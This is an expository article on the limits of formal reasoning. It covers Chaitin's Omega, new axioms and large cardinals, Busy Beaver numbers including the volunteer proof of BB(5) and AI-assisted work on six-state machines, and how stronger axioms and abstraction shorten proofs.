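Gregory Chaitin found another kind of fact that axioms leave open, using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million. There are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings, so fewer than one such string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

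Chaitin applied this to a number called Ω, the halting probability. It is defined for a programming language in which programs are strings of 0s and 1s, and no program is the beginning of a longer one. If each bit is chosen by a coin toss until the bits form a complete program, Ω is the probability of getting a program that eventually stops when run. Each program of K bits that stops adds 1/2ᴷ to Ω. If 0 and 110 were the only programs that ever stopped, Ω would be 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.101 in binary. In a real programming language infinitely many programs stop, and the digits of Ω go on forever without a pattern.

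The first N bits of Ω are enough to solve the halting problem for every program of up to N bits. One can do this by running all programs side by side and keeping a total, adding 1/2ᴷ whenever a K-bit program halts. The total rises towards Ω and eventually reaches the number formed by the first N bits. Any program of up to N bits that is still running at that point will never halt, because halting would add at least 1/2ᴺ and push the total above Ω.

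So no program much shorter than N bits can print the first N bits of Ω. If one could, a slightly longer program could work out which programs of up to N bits stop, collect everything they print, and print something that is not in the collection. But that slightly longer program would also have fewer than N bits, so its output would be in the collection. Chaitin's *The Limits of Mathematics* shows that in a version of the programming language Lisp, printing the first N bits of Ω takes a program of more than N − 8,000 bits.

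The same holds for axioms. Chaitin measures a formal system's complexity by the size of the smallest program that lists all its theorems. If a system of n bits settled many more than n bits of Ω, a program of little more than n bits could list the theorems and read off the answers, which is impossible. So a sound system of n bits can settle at most n + c bits of Ω, for some constant c, and *From Philosophy to Program Size* adds that this holds even if the bits are not consecutive. It can settle far fewer. According to *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017), Cristian Calude, building on work by Robert Solovay, showed that one can choose the programming language so that ZFC settles no bit of Ω after an initial run of 1s.

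Chaitin concludes in *The Halting Probability Omega* that essentially the only way to get bits of Ω is to add them as axioms. Extra reasoning power doesn't help with this kind of fact. The limit depends on the number of bits in the axioms, so a cleverer reasoner with the same axioms can at best reach the same bits sooner. Guessing doesn't help either, because the chance of getting k new bits right is 1 in 2ᵏ. Running programs and adding up the probabilities of those that halt will eventually show that a guess for Ω is too low, but never that it is too high.

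Not all new axioms are like this, because the number of bits in a system is a poor measure of how much mathematics it can prove. Once PA is in place, stating Con(PA) takes only a few more bits, and ZFC is vastly stronger than PA but still fits on a page. These additions barely raise Chaitin's limit, yet they settle Goodstein's theorem and many other questions. The bits of Ω would be nearly useless even if we were given them. A few thousand would in principle decide Goldbach's conjecture, but the time the running total takes to reach the first n bits grows faster than any computable function of n.

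### Does ordinary mathematics need new axioms?

Useful new axioms therefore have to be short and believable. Gödel spent decades urging mathematicians to look for some. Feferman recounts in *Does Mathematics Need New Axioms?* (1999) that from 1931 Gödel wanted them to settle undecided problems in arithmetic, and from 1947 also to settle the continuum hypothesis. He expected to find them mainly among statements about larger infinities.

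Set theorists now call such statements large cardinal axioms. One of the weakest is that an inaccessible cardinal exists. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size that cannot be reached from smaller sizes, even infinite ones, much as no finite number of steps such as doubling or taking powers leads from finite numbers to an infinite one. The sets one can build below it satisfy every axiom of ZFC, so its existence implies that ZFC is consistent. This axiom about infinite sizes therefore settles a question about whole numbers that ZFC leaves open.

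Large cardinals have also settled a question that people asked for its own sake. In the 1920s the Russian mathematician Nikolai Luzin studied the projective sets, which result from repeatedly taking shadows and complements of simple sets of points. He asked whether each one has a well-defined length or volume, and predicted that nobody would ever find out. ZFC does not decide the question, but the existence of infinitely many Woodin cardinals, which are much larger than the first inaccessible cardinal, implies that the answer is yes. However, no standard large cardinal axiom settles the continuum hypothesis.

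Walsh describes a pattern that may give us reason to believe these axioms. Set theorists have proposed many extensions of ZFC for very different reasons, and some contradict one another. Yet the natural ones can all be ranked by strength, and the stronger ones prove every arithmetical statement that the weaker ones prove. Walsh quotes the set theorist John Steel, who calls this "no divergence at the arithmetic level". Artificial systems, built using self-reference and other tricks, do not follow this pattern. Nobody has a precise definition of "natural", so nobody can prove that the pattern always holds, and Walsh allows that it may come from having too few examples. Still, it suggests that choosing axioms is more than a matter of taste, at least for questions about whole numbers. If so, better judgement about axioms could give a more capable reasoner real room to improve.

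How much this headroom is worth depends on whether mathematicians run into questions that need such axioms. Harvey Friedman, an American logician, has spent decades looking for simple ones. One of his examples concerns two functions f and g that take several whole numbers as inputs. Apart from finitely many exceptions, their values must lie between two fixed multiples, both greater than 1, of the largest input. Friedman's statement is that there are always infinite sets A, B and C of whole numbers such that:

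- A and the values of f on A all lie in C or among the values of g on B
- A and the values of f on B all lie in C or among the values of g on C

The two sets in each of these four pairings must have no elements in common. Friedman proved the statement using Mahlo cardinals, which are larger than the first inaccessible cardinals, and showed that ZFC cannot prove it if the existence of Mahlo cardinals is consistent. The statement comes from a survey of 6,561 statements of the same general form. A very weak system settles all but 12 of them, and those 12 are the same statement up to symmetry. Its origin in this survey makes it less contrived than a Gödel sentence, though nobody outside logic had been asking about it.

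Friedman also made the best-known conjecture on the other side, that elementary function arithmetic can prove every theorem in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, that is only about finite objects. He posted it on 16 April 1999 under the title *Grand conjectures*, and later work such as *Fermat's Last Theorem and Catalan's Conjecture in Weak Exponential Arithmetics* (2016) cites it. Elementary function arithmetic is much weaker than PA. It has addition, multiplication and powers, but allows induction only for properties that one can check by a search with a fixed limit. Even so, *Separating Bounded Arithmetics by Herbrand Consistency* (2010) notes that it can formalise much of number theory.

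The conjecture has to be about what mathematicians usually publish, because some well-known finite theorems need more than elementary function arithmetic. One is Ramsey's theorem about groups at parties, when the relations may involve any number of guests at once. The party size it requires grows like a tower of powers, and elementary function arithmetic cannot prove that such towers always have a value. PA can prove the theorem easily, so even this exception is far from needing new axioms.

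Fermat's Last Theorem is a good test because its proof seemed to need axioms beyond ZFC. The theorem says that for any whole number n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. Andrew Wiles's proof, completed in 1994, uses tools from Alexander Grothendieck's algebraic geometry. Grothendieck had founded those tools on "universes", and assuming that universes exist is equivalent to assuming that inaccessible cardinals exist, so the proof, read literally, went beyond ZFC.

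Few experts thought that Wiles' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed a large cardinal axiom, as the title of *Andrew Wiles' Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, As Expected, Does Not Require a Large Cardinal Axiom* (2023) suggests. The paper discusses work by the philosopher and logician Colin McLarty, who rebuilt Grothendieck's large structures in finite-order arithmetic. This system has whole numbers, sets of whole numbers, sets of those sets, and so on for any finite number of levels, and it is far weaker than ZFC. In 2011 Angus Macintyre outlined how the proof might be carried out in Peano arithmetic (PA), but his outline is not a complete proof. Friedman's conjecture, if true, would mean the theorem can be proved in a system even weaker than PA.

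Mathematicians already had axioms as strong as McLarty's by the early twentieth century. Finding a proof from them took until 1994.

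## What do Busy Beaver numbers show about the limits of reasoners?

A question can stay open because nobody has found a proof or because the axioms are too weak to give one, and it is often hard to tell which. The Busy Beaver numbers include both cases. Proving the early values took only hard work, but ZFC cannot settle the later ones.

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver numbers in 1962. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. There are only finitely many such machines for each n, so each BB(n) is a definite whole number, even if nobody knows how to find it.

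### The two-state champion

A one-state machine either stops at its first step or moves in one direction over blank squares forever, so BB(1) = 1. With two states, A and B, the longest-running machine that stops uses this table, in which 0 stands for a blank square:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | stop |

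The machine starts in state A, and the instruction to stop counts as a step.

1. A reads a blank, writes 1, moves right and switches to B.
2. B reads a blank, writes 1, moves left and switches to A.
3. A reads the 1 from step 1, leaves it there, moves left and switches to B.
4. B reads a blank, writes 1, moves left and switches to A.
5. A reads a blank, writes 1, moves right and switches to B.
6. B reads the 1 from step 4 and stops.

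The tape now has four 1s in a row. Each of the four entries in the table can be filled in nine ways, because two symbols, two directions and two next states give eight combinations, and stopping is the ninth. That makes 9⁴ = 6,561 two-state machines, and none of those that stop takes more than six steps, so BB(2) = 6. The next values are BB(3) = 21, BB(4) = 107 and BB(5) = 47,176,870, and nobody knows any later ones.

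### Faster than anything a program can compute

Anyone who knew BB(n) could find out whether a given n-state machine ever halts by running it for BB(n) steps and checking whether it is still running. A program that computed BB(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. In fact, BB eventually overtakes every function that a program can compute.

Let f be such a function, for example one whose value at n is a tower of n tens, each the exponent of the one below. We can assume that f never decreases, because otherwise we can replace f(n) with the largest of f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). We build a machine in two parts. The first part uses n states to write n 1s in a row. The second part reads n from the tape, computes f(2n + 1), and counts down from that number to 0 before it stops. The second part needs c states, where c depends on f but not on n.

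The whole machine has n + c states and runs for more than f(2n + 1) steps. When n is at least c, n + c is at most 2n. Adding states never lowers BB, so BB(2n) is also greater than f(2n + 1). Since f never decreases either, BB is greater than f at both 2n and 2n + 1. This holds for every n from c upwards, so BB is greater than f from 2c onwards.

### How volunteers settled BB(5)

Predictions about how far people would get with these numbers have a poor record. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present". Twenty years later Allen Brady published a proof that BB(4) = 107, although he had checked the last few machines by reading long printouts until he was satisfied that they would never stop. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove that this number was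 BB(5), but researchers proved it in 2024, 35 years after the machine was found.

The hard part was to show that no other five-state machine stops later. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of volunteers did this. A five-state table has ten entries with 21 options each, so there are 16,679,880,978,201 possible tables. Most of these differ only in ways that have no effect on the run. The volunteers' program therefore starts with an almost empty table and runs the machine until it needs a missing entry. It then tries the options for that entry, treating states that differ only in name as the same. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

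If a machine stops within 47,176,870 steps, a computer can show this by running it. The other machines need a proof that they never stop, and the volunteers wrote programs called deciders to produce such proofs for large families of machines at a time. Some deciders look for loops, and most of the others look for a set of situations that the machine can never leave. For example, one machine has a single state. It writes 1 and moves right when it reads a blank, and it stops when it reads 1. It starts on a blank square with only blanks to the right. Every step leads to another situation of that kind, so it never reads a 1 and runs forever.

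No decider can work for every machine, because one that did would solve the halting problem, so contributors kept inventing new ones. One of the most productive techniques came from a program that Georgi Georgiev, known online as Skelet, had published in 2003 as about 6,000 lines of undocumented code. An improved version decided more than 99.87% of the machines that the loop deciders had left.

The deciders could not settle thirteen machines, so each of these needed its own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, eventually loops, but only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ apparently chaotic steps. Another keeps two counters written in a number system based on the Fibonacci numbers. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) reports that the volunteers generally considered Skelet #1 and Skelet #17 the hardest. The article is devoted to proving that Skelet #17 never stops, and the machine-checked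 version of that proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

Tristan Stérin had started the project, bbchallenge.org, in 2022. Hundreds of people joined the discussion, mostly on the chat service Discord. Most contributors had no academic post, and many were students or software engineers. In spring 2024 one of them, known only as mxdys, unexpectedly released a complete proof in Rocq. It checks both the list of machines and the deciders, so nobody has to trust that the volunteers missed nothing. In February, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the community's monthly newsletter, reported that the paper had been accepted for the 2026 Symposium on Theory of Computing, a leading conference. According to *TMBR*, Marcelo Fornet used the AI model Claude in July to translate the proof into Lean, except for Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. Those two were translated within the next two weeks.

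### The jump to six states

BB(6) is so large that ordinary notation is useless for it, but Donald Knuth's arrow notation helps. One arrow means a power, so 2↑4 is 2⁴, or 16. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so 2↑↑4 is a tower of four 2s, 2^(2^(2^2)), or 65,536. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation in the same way, so 2↑↑↑3 is 2↑↑(2↑↑2), which is also 65,536.

In 2010, the record for a six-state machine that eventually stops was a run of more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps. In 2022, Pavel Kropitz found a machine that runs for more steps than the value of a power tower of fifteen tens. Blanchard and colleagues now give the bound BB(6) > 2↑↑↑5. The value of a power tower of 65,536 twos is the height of a second tower of twos, and the value of that second tower is 2↑↑↑5. mxdys found a machine that runs for more steps than this in June 2025, and BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* still lists it as the champion.

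No computer runs such machines step by step. A program has to discover and prove rules about what the machine does to a whole pattern on the tape, then use them to skip ahead. So even a lower bound on BB(6) takes some reasoning.

Finding an exact value would take much more, because of machines like Antihydra. In June 2024, mxdys picked it out from the six-state machines that were still undecided, and the contributor Racheline showed that it carries out a simple calculation with whole numbers. It starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies the number by 3/2, rounding down. It also keeps a counter, which starts at 0 and at each turn goes up by 2 if the current number is even and down by 1 if it is odd. The machine stops if the counter would fall below 0, which happens when there have been more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

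| Number | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 |
| 18 | 6 |
| 27 | 5 |
| 40 | 7 |
| 60 | 9 |
| 90 | 11 |
| 135 | 10 |
| 202 | 12 |
| 303 | 11 |
| 454 | 13 |
| 681 | 12 |
| 1,021 | 11 |
| 1,531 | 10 |
| 2,296 | 12 |

The rule resembles the one in the Collatz conjecture, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. In both cases the next step depends on whether a number is odd or even, and nobody can predict far ahead which it will be without doing the calculation.

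Antihydra almost certainly runs forever. Its counter rises by 2 when the next number is even and falls by 1 when it is odd, so if odd and even numbers came up like heads and tails, the counter would gain half a point per turn on average. Let p be the chance that the counter ever falls one point below its current value. Half the time, the next number is odd and this happens at once. Otherwise, the counter rises by 2 and must then fall by 3, which has probability p³. So p = 1/2 + p³/2, and the solution that applies here is about 0.618. With the counter at 12, the machine stops only if the counter falls 13 points, which has probability p¹³, or about 1 in 500. After a thousand turns, the counter should be near 500, and the chance of ever stopping falls below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

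But the numbers are not random, and a proof would have to show that odd numbers never become frequent enough to stop the machine. Each odd number starts a run of odd numbers, and the run's length is the number of times the number just below it can be halved without a remainder. For example, 680 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 85, so 681 starts a run of three: 681, 1,021 and 1,531. The numbers in the sequence grow by half each turn, so after n turns they are large enough to allow a run of about 0.58n odd numbers. The counter should then be at about 0.5n, so a run that long would stop the machine. Such a run would be an extraordinary coincidence, but nobody knows how to prove that it never happens.

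Researchers call such machines cryptids, and BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists about twenty with six states. The volunteers describe Antihydra as "probviously" non-halting, a blend of "probably" and "obviously". Others, such as Lucy's Moonlight, probviously halt, but nobody has proved that either. Space Needle halts only if a certain sequence reaches a power of 2. In September 2026 a contributor, Seiji, extended the calculation to 100 million terms without finding a power of 2. The last term has over 94 million binary digits. A power of 2 that long could be halved evenly at least 94 million times, but none of the terms could be halved more than 25 times.

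### Machines that AI has settled

AI systems settled whether many Turing machines halt in 2026, though they did not settle Antihydra. At the end of 2025, mxdys's list had 1,326 undecided six-state machines, counting machines with equivalent behaviour only once. Later lists on BusyBeaverWiki had 1,214 at the end of February, 1,094 at the end of June, 797 by the end of September and 608 by 30 October. The October figure is 1,303 if equivalent machines are counted separately. Some of the earlier reductions came from better merging of equivalent machines, but BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* for September attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers.

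The volunteers run a similar contest for machines with two states and five symbols. According to BusyBeaverWiki, a contributor solved 22 of these machines with the help of GPT-6 and Aristotle, an AI theorem prover, and mxdys confirmed the proofs in Rocq on 3 November 2026. That left 37 machines, including Hydra, the cryptid that Antihydra was named after.

So far, AI has mainly sped up the kind of work that the volunteers did for BB(5). A batch of six-state machines solved in September included 31 closely related counters, which write numbers on the tape in unusual notations and keep adding to them. Their behaviour is complicated but regular, so someone patient enough can describe it completely. Antihydra's behaviour has been described since 2024, but solving it requires a new idea about the numbers involved.

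### A machine that looks for a contradiction

A better mathematician might be able to determine whether Antihydra halts. But for some larger machines, we can prove that no mathematician working from the usual axioms could do so.

One can build such a machine by writing a program that searches the theorems of ZFC for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and converting it into a Turing machine with some definite number of states. If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove that this machine runs forever.

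Suppose the machine has k states and ZFC could prove that BB(k) equals some number b. ZFC could also prove, by tracing the run, that the machine is still running after b steps. Together, these results would prove that the machine never stops, and therefore that ZFC is consistent. So if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of BB(k), or of any later Busy Beaver number, since adding unused states does not change the machine's run.

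To find out how soon this happens, people try to make the machine as small as possible. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit example, with 7,910 states. That machine tests Harvey Friedman's statement about graphs rather than searching directly for a contradiction. Stefan O'Rear soon built a 748-state machine that does search for a contradiction. Like Yedidia and Aaronson, he wrote the program in a simple programming language and used a compiler to turn it into states.

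Builders can also save states by dropping axioms. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* explains that ZFC can prove the same machines never stop without the axiom of choice, so the search can leave it out. Andrew Wade's 432-state machine of August 2025 also leaves out the axiom of regularity, which prevents sets from containing themselves, because removing it doesn't affect whether ZF is consistent.

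That record stood for about a year, until people began using AI systems to lower it. In September 2026 a Twitter user called Mira used GPT-6 Astra to find a machine with 387 states, and had reduced it to 256 by the end of the month. A 254-state version followed on 13 October, and Jeff Ketchersid had Claude write a machine-checked proof for it. Elliot Glazer, also using ChatGPT, reached 230 states on 19 October. Two days later Vladimir Reshetnikov reached 215, with a formal proof written by Claude. ZFC can prove the value of BB(5), so the first Busy Beaver number whose value it cannot prove lies between BB(6) and BB(215).

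PA is weaker than ZFC, so it cannot prove that the 215-state machine runs forever either. A Mastodon post by theHigherGeometer (2026) describes a smaller machine, with 192 states, that stops only if New Foundations, a set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937, is inconsistent. A contributor found it with GPT-6 Astra on 16 November. New Foundations is stronger than PA, so PA cannot prove that this machine runs forever. ZFC can prove this, so the machine does not improve the record for ZFC.

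These sizes are only upper limits, and they reflect how much effort people have put into shrinking the machines. Aaronson guessed in 2020 that PA already cannot determine BB(10) and that ZFC cannot determine BB(20). After mxdys found the current six-state champion, Aaronson wondered in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* whether to lower the guess for ZFC to 7, 8 or 9 states. Nobody has proved anything close to this. People designed all the machines above to search for contradictions, but it might happen to be just as hard to prove whether some smaller machines halt, as may be the case for Antihydra.

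### An endless ladder for intelligence?

In February 2026, Franz Huschenbeth suggested a "Busy Beaver Intelligence Scale" in a Lean community (2026) chat. It would rate an AI by which Busy Beaver value it can prove. The idea is appealing because the sequence never ends, no program can compute all its values, and proving each value requires everything needed to prove the earlier ones.

Each value also settles a stock of other problems. Friedman gave a theorem about this in a comment under Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier*. ZFC proves a value for BB(n) exactly when it can prove, for every machine with up to n states that never stops, that it never stops. BusyBeaverWiki lists the smallest machines so far for some well-known questions:

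| The machine stops only if | States |
|---|---|
| the Collatz rule has a second cycle besides 4, 2, 1 | 14 |
| some power of 2 above 2⁸ has no digit 2 in base 3 | 14 |
| Goldbach's conjecture is false | 21 |
| an odd perfect number exists (a number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) | 37 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem is false | 90 |
| the Riemann hypothesis, about how the primes are spread out, is false | 95 |
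| ZFC is inconsistent | 215 |

Anyone who proves the value of BB(21) must therefore also settle Goldbach's conjecture. Aaronson noted, crediting Oscar Cunningham, that adding the true value of BB(215) to PA as an axiom would make it possible to prove that ZFC is consistent.

Gregory Chaitin, who defined Ω, built a model of evolution around the same task. In *Proving Darwin* (2012), an organism is a program that outputs a whole number, and a larger number means a fitter organism. Random mutations rewrite the program, and a mutant replaces its parent only if it outputs a larger number. No general method for naming large numbers with short programs is best, so evolution never runs out of improvements. Chaitin proved that the organism reaches the largest number any N-bit program can output after roughly N² to N³ mutations, whereas trying programs blindly would take about 2ᴺ attempts. These mutations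 raise an estimate of Ω bit by bit, and better estimates allow larger outputs.

Chaitin's model depends on an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, to remove mutants that would run forever. Without it, nobody could always tell whether a mutant was still computing a huge number or would never halt. So Chaitin's result shows that the task is inexhaustible, but not that a real organism or reasoner could keep making progress on it.

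No program can print correct Busy Beaver values for infinitely many n without ever printing a wrong one. If one could, we could compute an upper bound on BB(n) by waiting until it printed the value for n or for some larger number, but no computable function is an upper bound on BB. Every program that makes no mistakes therefore gets only finitely many values, however intelligent it is. This ceiling can differ between programs, and none is the highest possible, because for any n some program prints BB(n) correctly. But that program may simply have the number stored in it. High up on the scale, the difference between two reasoners may be that one has a true axiom the other lacks, which is not the same as being better at reasoning.

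The scale is also too coarse for rating AI systems. Only five values have proofs, and those proofs are on the internet. A participant in the same Lean chat who had Claude prove the value of BB(4) acknowledged that a proof was already in its training data. The next step is BB(6), which requires settling Antihydra and all the other six-state cryptids, so an AI could become much better at mathematics without moving up the scale. A comment under Aaronson's *Busy Beaver Updates* imagines superintelligent AIs that manage the six-state machines and then "struggle forever with the 7-state machines". In February 2026, 18,195,192 seven-state machines were still undecided. The number of undecided machines at a given size is a better measure because it changes from month to month, but it gives a routine counter the same weight as Antihydra.

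A more basic problem is that the values explain very little. The proof of BB(5) produced good deciders and uncovered some remarkable machines, but the number 47,176,870 itself has hardly any use. The problems in the table are interesting for other reasons. James Randels's 1965 doctoral dissertation described how to build a machine with fewer than 400 states that would search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody knew whether it would stop until 1994, when Wiles proved the theorem, and therefore that the machine runs forever, using ideas about elliptic curves. Number theorists have used those ideas ever since. If someone had simply told them in 1965 that the machine never stops, they would have known that the theorem was true, but not why.

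## How much can a better reasoner gain while the axioms stay the same?

Two reasoners who accept the same axioms and have unlimited time can prove the same theorems, since even a program that lists every theorem eventually reaches each one. They can therefore differ in what they can prove only when time is limited. How large that difference can be depends on how long proofs get and how much a clever reasoner can shorten them.

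### No formula for the length of a proof

Some short theorems have only extremely long proofs. In any consistent formal system that contains PA and whose axioms a program can recognise, there is no computable function f such that every theorem with n symbols has a proof of at most f(n) symbols. This rules out even functions that grow as fast as a tower of n tens.

If f existed, a program P could decide whether any given statement is a theorem. Like the program that lists every theorem, P would run the proof checker on one string after another, but it could stop after the strings of length f(n).

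We could use P to write a variant of Rosser's program R, called Q, that always stops. Q takes the text of a program A and prints NO if "A prints YES when run on its own text" is a theorem, and YES if it isn't. When run on its own text, Q prints YES exactly when the system cannot prove that it does. But by tracing the run, the system can prove which answer Q prints. Either answer therefore leads to a contradiction, so neither P nor f can exist.

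It follows that for infinitely many n, some theorem with n symbols has no proof shorter than a tower of n tens. (If there were only finitely many exceptions, we could write them into f as a table.) So for any time limit, some short theorems have proofs too long to write down in time. A reasoner also can't work out in advance when to give up on a statement, because a reliable rule for that would do the job of P. But we can't tell from the argument which theorems have the enormous proofs, and they might all be ones that nobody would think of asking about.

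### Stronger axioms and shorter proofs

One family of examples comes from consistency statements such as "PA has no proof of 0 = S0 with fewer than n symbols". If PA is consistent, it can prove this for each n by checking every string up to that length, but that proof is exponentially long. Shorter proofs may exist, but *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by the logician Pavel Pudlák that any such proof must have a length at least on the order of the square root of n. When n is 10¹⁰⁰, that is around 10⁵⁰ symbols, too many for anyone to write out.

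Adding the axiom Con(PA) removes the difficulty. If PA has no proof of a contradiction, it has none with fewer than n symbols, so one only has to substitute the value of n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) explains that the length of this proof grows only like the number of digits in n. So besides settling a new question, the axiom gives a short proof of a theorem that PA could already prove, but only with a proof too long to write out.

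Gödel announced a general result of this kind in 1936. He compared the levels of finite-order arithmetic, where first-order arithmetic is about numbers alone and each higher order adds another level of sets. *Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) reports Gödel's claim that, for any computable function g, infinitely many theorems have a shortest proof at one order that is longer than g(l), where l is the length of their shortest proof at the next order up. In Gödel's words, moving up an order makes it possible "to shorten, by an extraordinary amount, infinitely many of the proofs already available". He gave no proof, and Samuel Buss published the first one in 1994.

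A related theorem by Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski has a much easier proof. Take a system T, such as PA, and an axiom A that T cannot prove, such as Con(PA). For any statement B, T with A added proves "A or B" in two lines, by stating A and then adding "or B". If some computable function limited how much longer T's own proof has to be whenever T can also prove "A or B", a program could decide whether T proves it by trying every proof up to that limit. But T proves "A or B" exactly when T together with the negation of A proves B. This system is consistent, because T cannot prove A, so by the argument about Q no program can decide what it proves, and therefore no such function exists.

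Any axiom that proves something new therefore also shortens the proofs of some old theorems, and no computable function bounds how much. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) includes a machine-checked version of the theorem.

The condition that the axiom proves something new is important, because a richer language alone may barely shorten proofs. *Hilbert's Program Then and Now* describes how allowing a little more induction in PRA, a very weak arithmetic, shortens some proofs enormously. Two systems that then add sets of numbers, but prove no new statements about numbers alone, hardly shorten proofs any further.

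### Boolos's curious inference

The proofs above shrink because of a change of axioms, and the theorems are of interest mainly to logicians. In 1987 the American philosopher George Boolos published an example, "A Curious Inference", that is easier to picture. It has five premises about a function f and a property D:

- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, n + 1) = f(1, n) + 2
- f(m + 1, n + 1) = f(m, f(m + 1, n))
- 1 has property D
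- if n has property D, so does n + 1

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D. This is obviously correct, since f(5, 5) is a number and whenever a number has D, the next number has it too.

But f(5, 5) is a very large number. The premises imply that f(1, n) is 2n, f(2, n) is 2ⁿ, and f(3, n) is a tower of n twos. Then f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. The premises don't include induction, so the direct proof has to show that 1 has property D, then 2, then 3, and so on up to f(5, 5).

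First-order logic can make general claims only about the objects under discussion, here the numbers, while second-order logic can also make them about sets or properties of those objects. Boolos estimated that any proof of the conclusion in a standard first-order system has at least f(4, 4) symbols. If the system also forbids lemmas, the number of steps is comparable to f(5, 5), according to *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor et al., 2022). Lemmas don't help much here because, as *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) points out, the one we need is about all properties, which first-order logic cannot express.

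With sets, the proof fits on a page. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. Let N be the set of things that belong to every inductive set. For each m, let P(m) be the set of all n for which f(m, n) is in N.

1. The things with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has property D. It is enough to show that f(5, 5) is in N.
2. P(1) is inductive, because f(1, 1) = 2 is in N, and adding 2 to a member of N gives another member.
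3. If P(m) is inductive, so is P(m + 1). It contains 1, because f(m + 1, 1) = 2. If it contains n, then f(m + 1, n) is in N and therefore in every inductive set, including P(m). So f(m, f(m + 1, n)) is in N. By the third premise this is f(m + 1, n + 1), so P(m + 1) contains n + 1.
4. Using step 3 four times shows that P(5) is inductive. It therefore contains 5, which means that f(5, 5) is in N.

Once someone has thought of the sets N and P(m), the rest is fairly routine. Benzmüller and colleagues tested this on automated theorem provers, none of which could solve the problem unaided. Given just the definitions of "inductive" and P, several provers found the lemmas and completed the proof. With the two definitions merged into one, the prover E took a few milliseconds.

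The difference in proof length can be large even when a problem involves only small numbers. Ketland considers 100 people who each live in exactly one of 99 houses, so at least two must share a house. Proving this takes a few lines with numbers and sets. Without them, we have to state "there are 100 people" by listing a hundred different individuals, and Ketland thinks the shortest proof probably has more than 10⁸ symbols.

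Boolos was comparing two logics, but ZFC already has all the sets that his short proof uses. Two reasoners could therefore start from his premises with the same ZFC axioms and get different results. One might work from each number to the next and never reach the conclusion, while the other could define N and reach it in a page.

### What more time can buy

Barkeshli and colleagues offer a rough model of how hard it is to find a proof. If a reasoner has b choices at each step and the proof has D steps, trying everything takes about bᴰ attempts. Good provers avoid most of the bad choices, so the model replaces b with a smaller "effective" number that need not be much above 1. The time T to find a proof is then roughly

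T ≈ b^(αm)

where m is the length of the shortest proof and α is a constant somewhere near 1. Turning this around, the longest proof within reach has a length of about log T / (α log b).

When α = 1 and b = 1.1, the reasoner rarely goes wrong. A thousandfold increase in time then adds about 72 steps (log 1000 / log 1.1). The table gives the longest proof within reach for different values of b, with time measured in units of one attempt.

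| Time available | b = 1.1 | b = 1.05 | b = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 290 steps | 566 steps | 2,777 steps |
| 10¹⁵ | 362 steps | 708 steps | 3,471 steps |

Better judgement about what to try next extends a reasoner's reach far more than speed does. Lowering b from 1.1 to 1.05 nearly doubles the reach at 10¹². With b still at 1.1, the reasoner would need about 280 billion times as much time for the same gain.

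Planning also helps. A search that works forwards from the axioms and backwards from the goal, and stores everything it finds, only has to go halfway from each end. With ten choices per step and a proof of 20 steps, that reduces 10²⁰ attempts to about 2 × 10¹⁰. A reasoner who can guess every tenth step and fill in the gaps is faster still. But in each case the time still grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The model is only a sketch, and nobody has measured b or α for mathematics as a whole.

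Nobody knows whether search has to slow down like this. P versus NP, still open in late November 2026, is in effect the question of whether finding a short proof is much harder than checking one. If P equals NP, some program can find any proof of n symbols in time limited by a fixed power of n, though that power might be too large for the program to be useful. Most computer scientists expect that P does not equal NP.

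### How abstraction shortens proofs

According to Barkeshli and colleagues, the main way past the limit is to reduce m by using abstractions, which are definitions or lemmas that condense a long piece of reasoning into one reusable step. Ordinary numerals are an old example. In the basic language of PA, a million is written as a million S's followed by a 0, while decimal notation takes seven digits.

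Abstractions shorten proofs most when they are nested. If each lemma in a chain uses the previous one twice, each lemma's proof can be a few lines long, but proving the tenth without citing the others would mean writing out the first lemma's proof 512 times.

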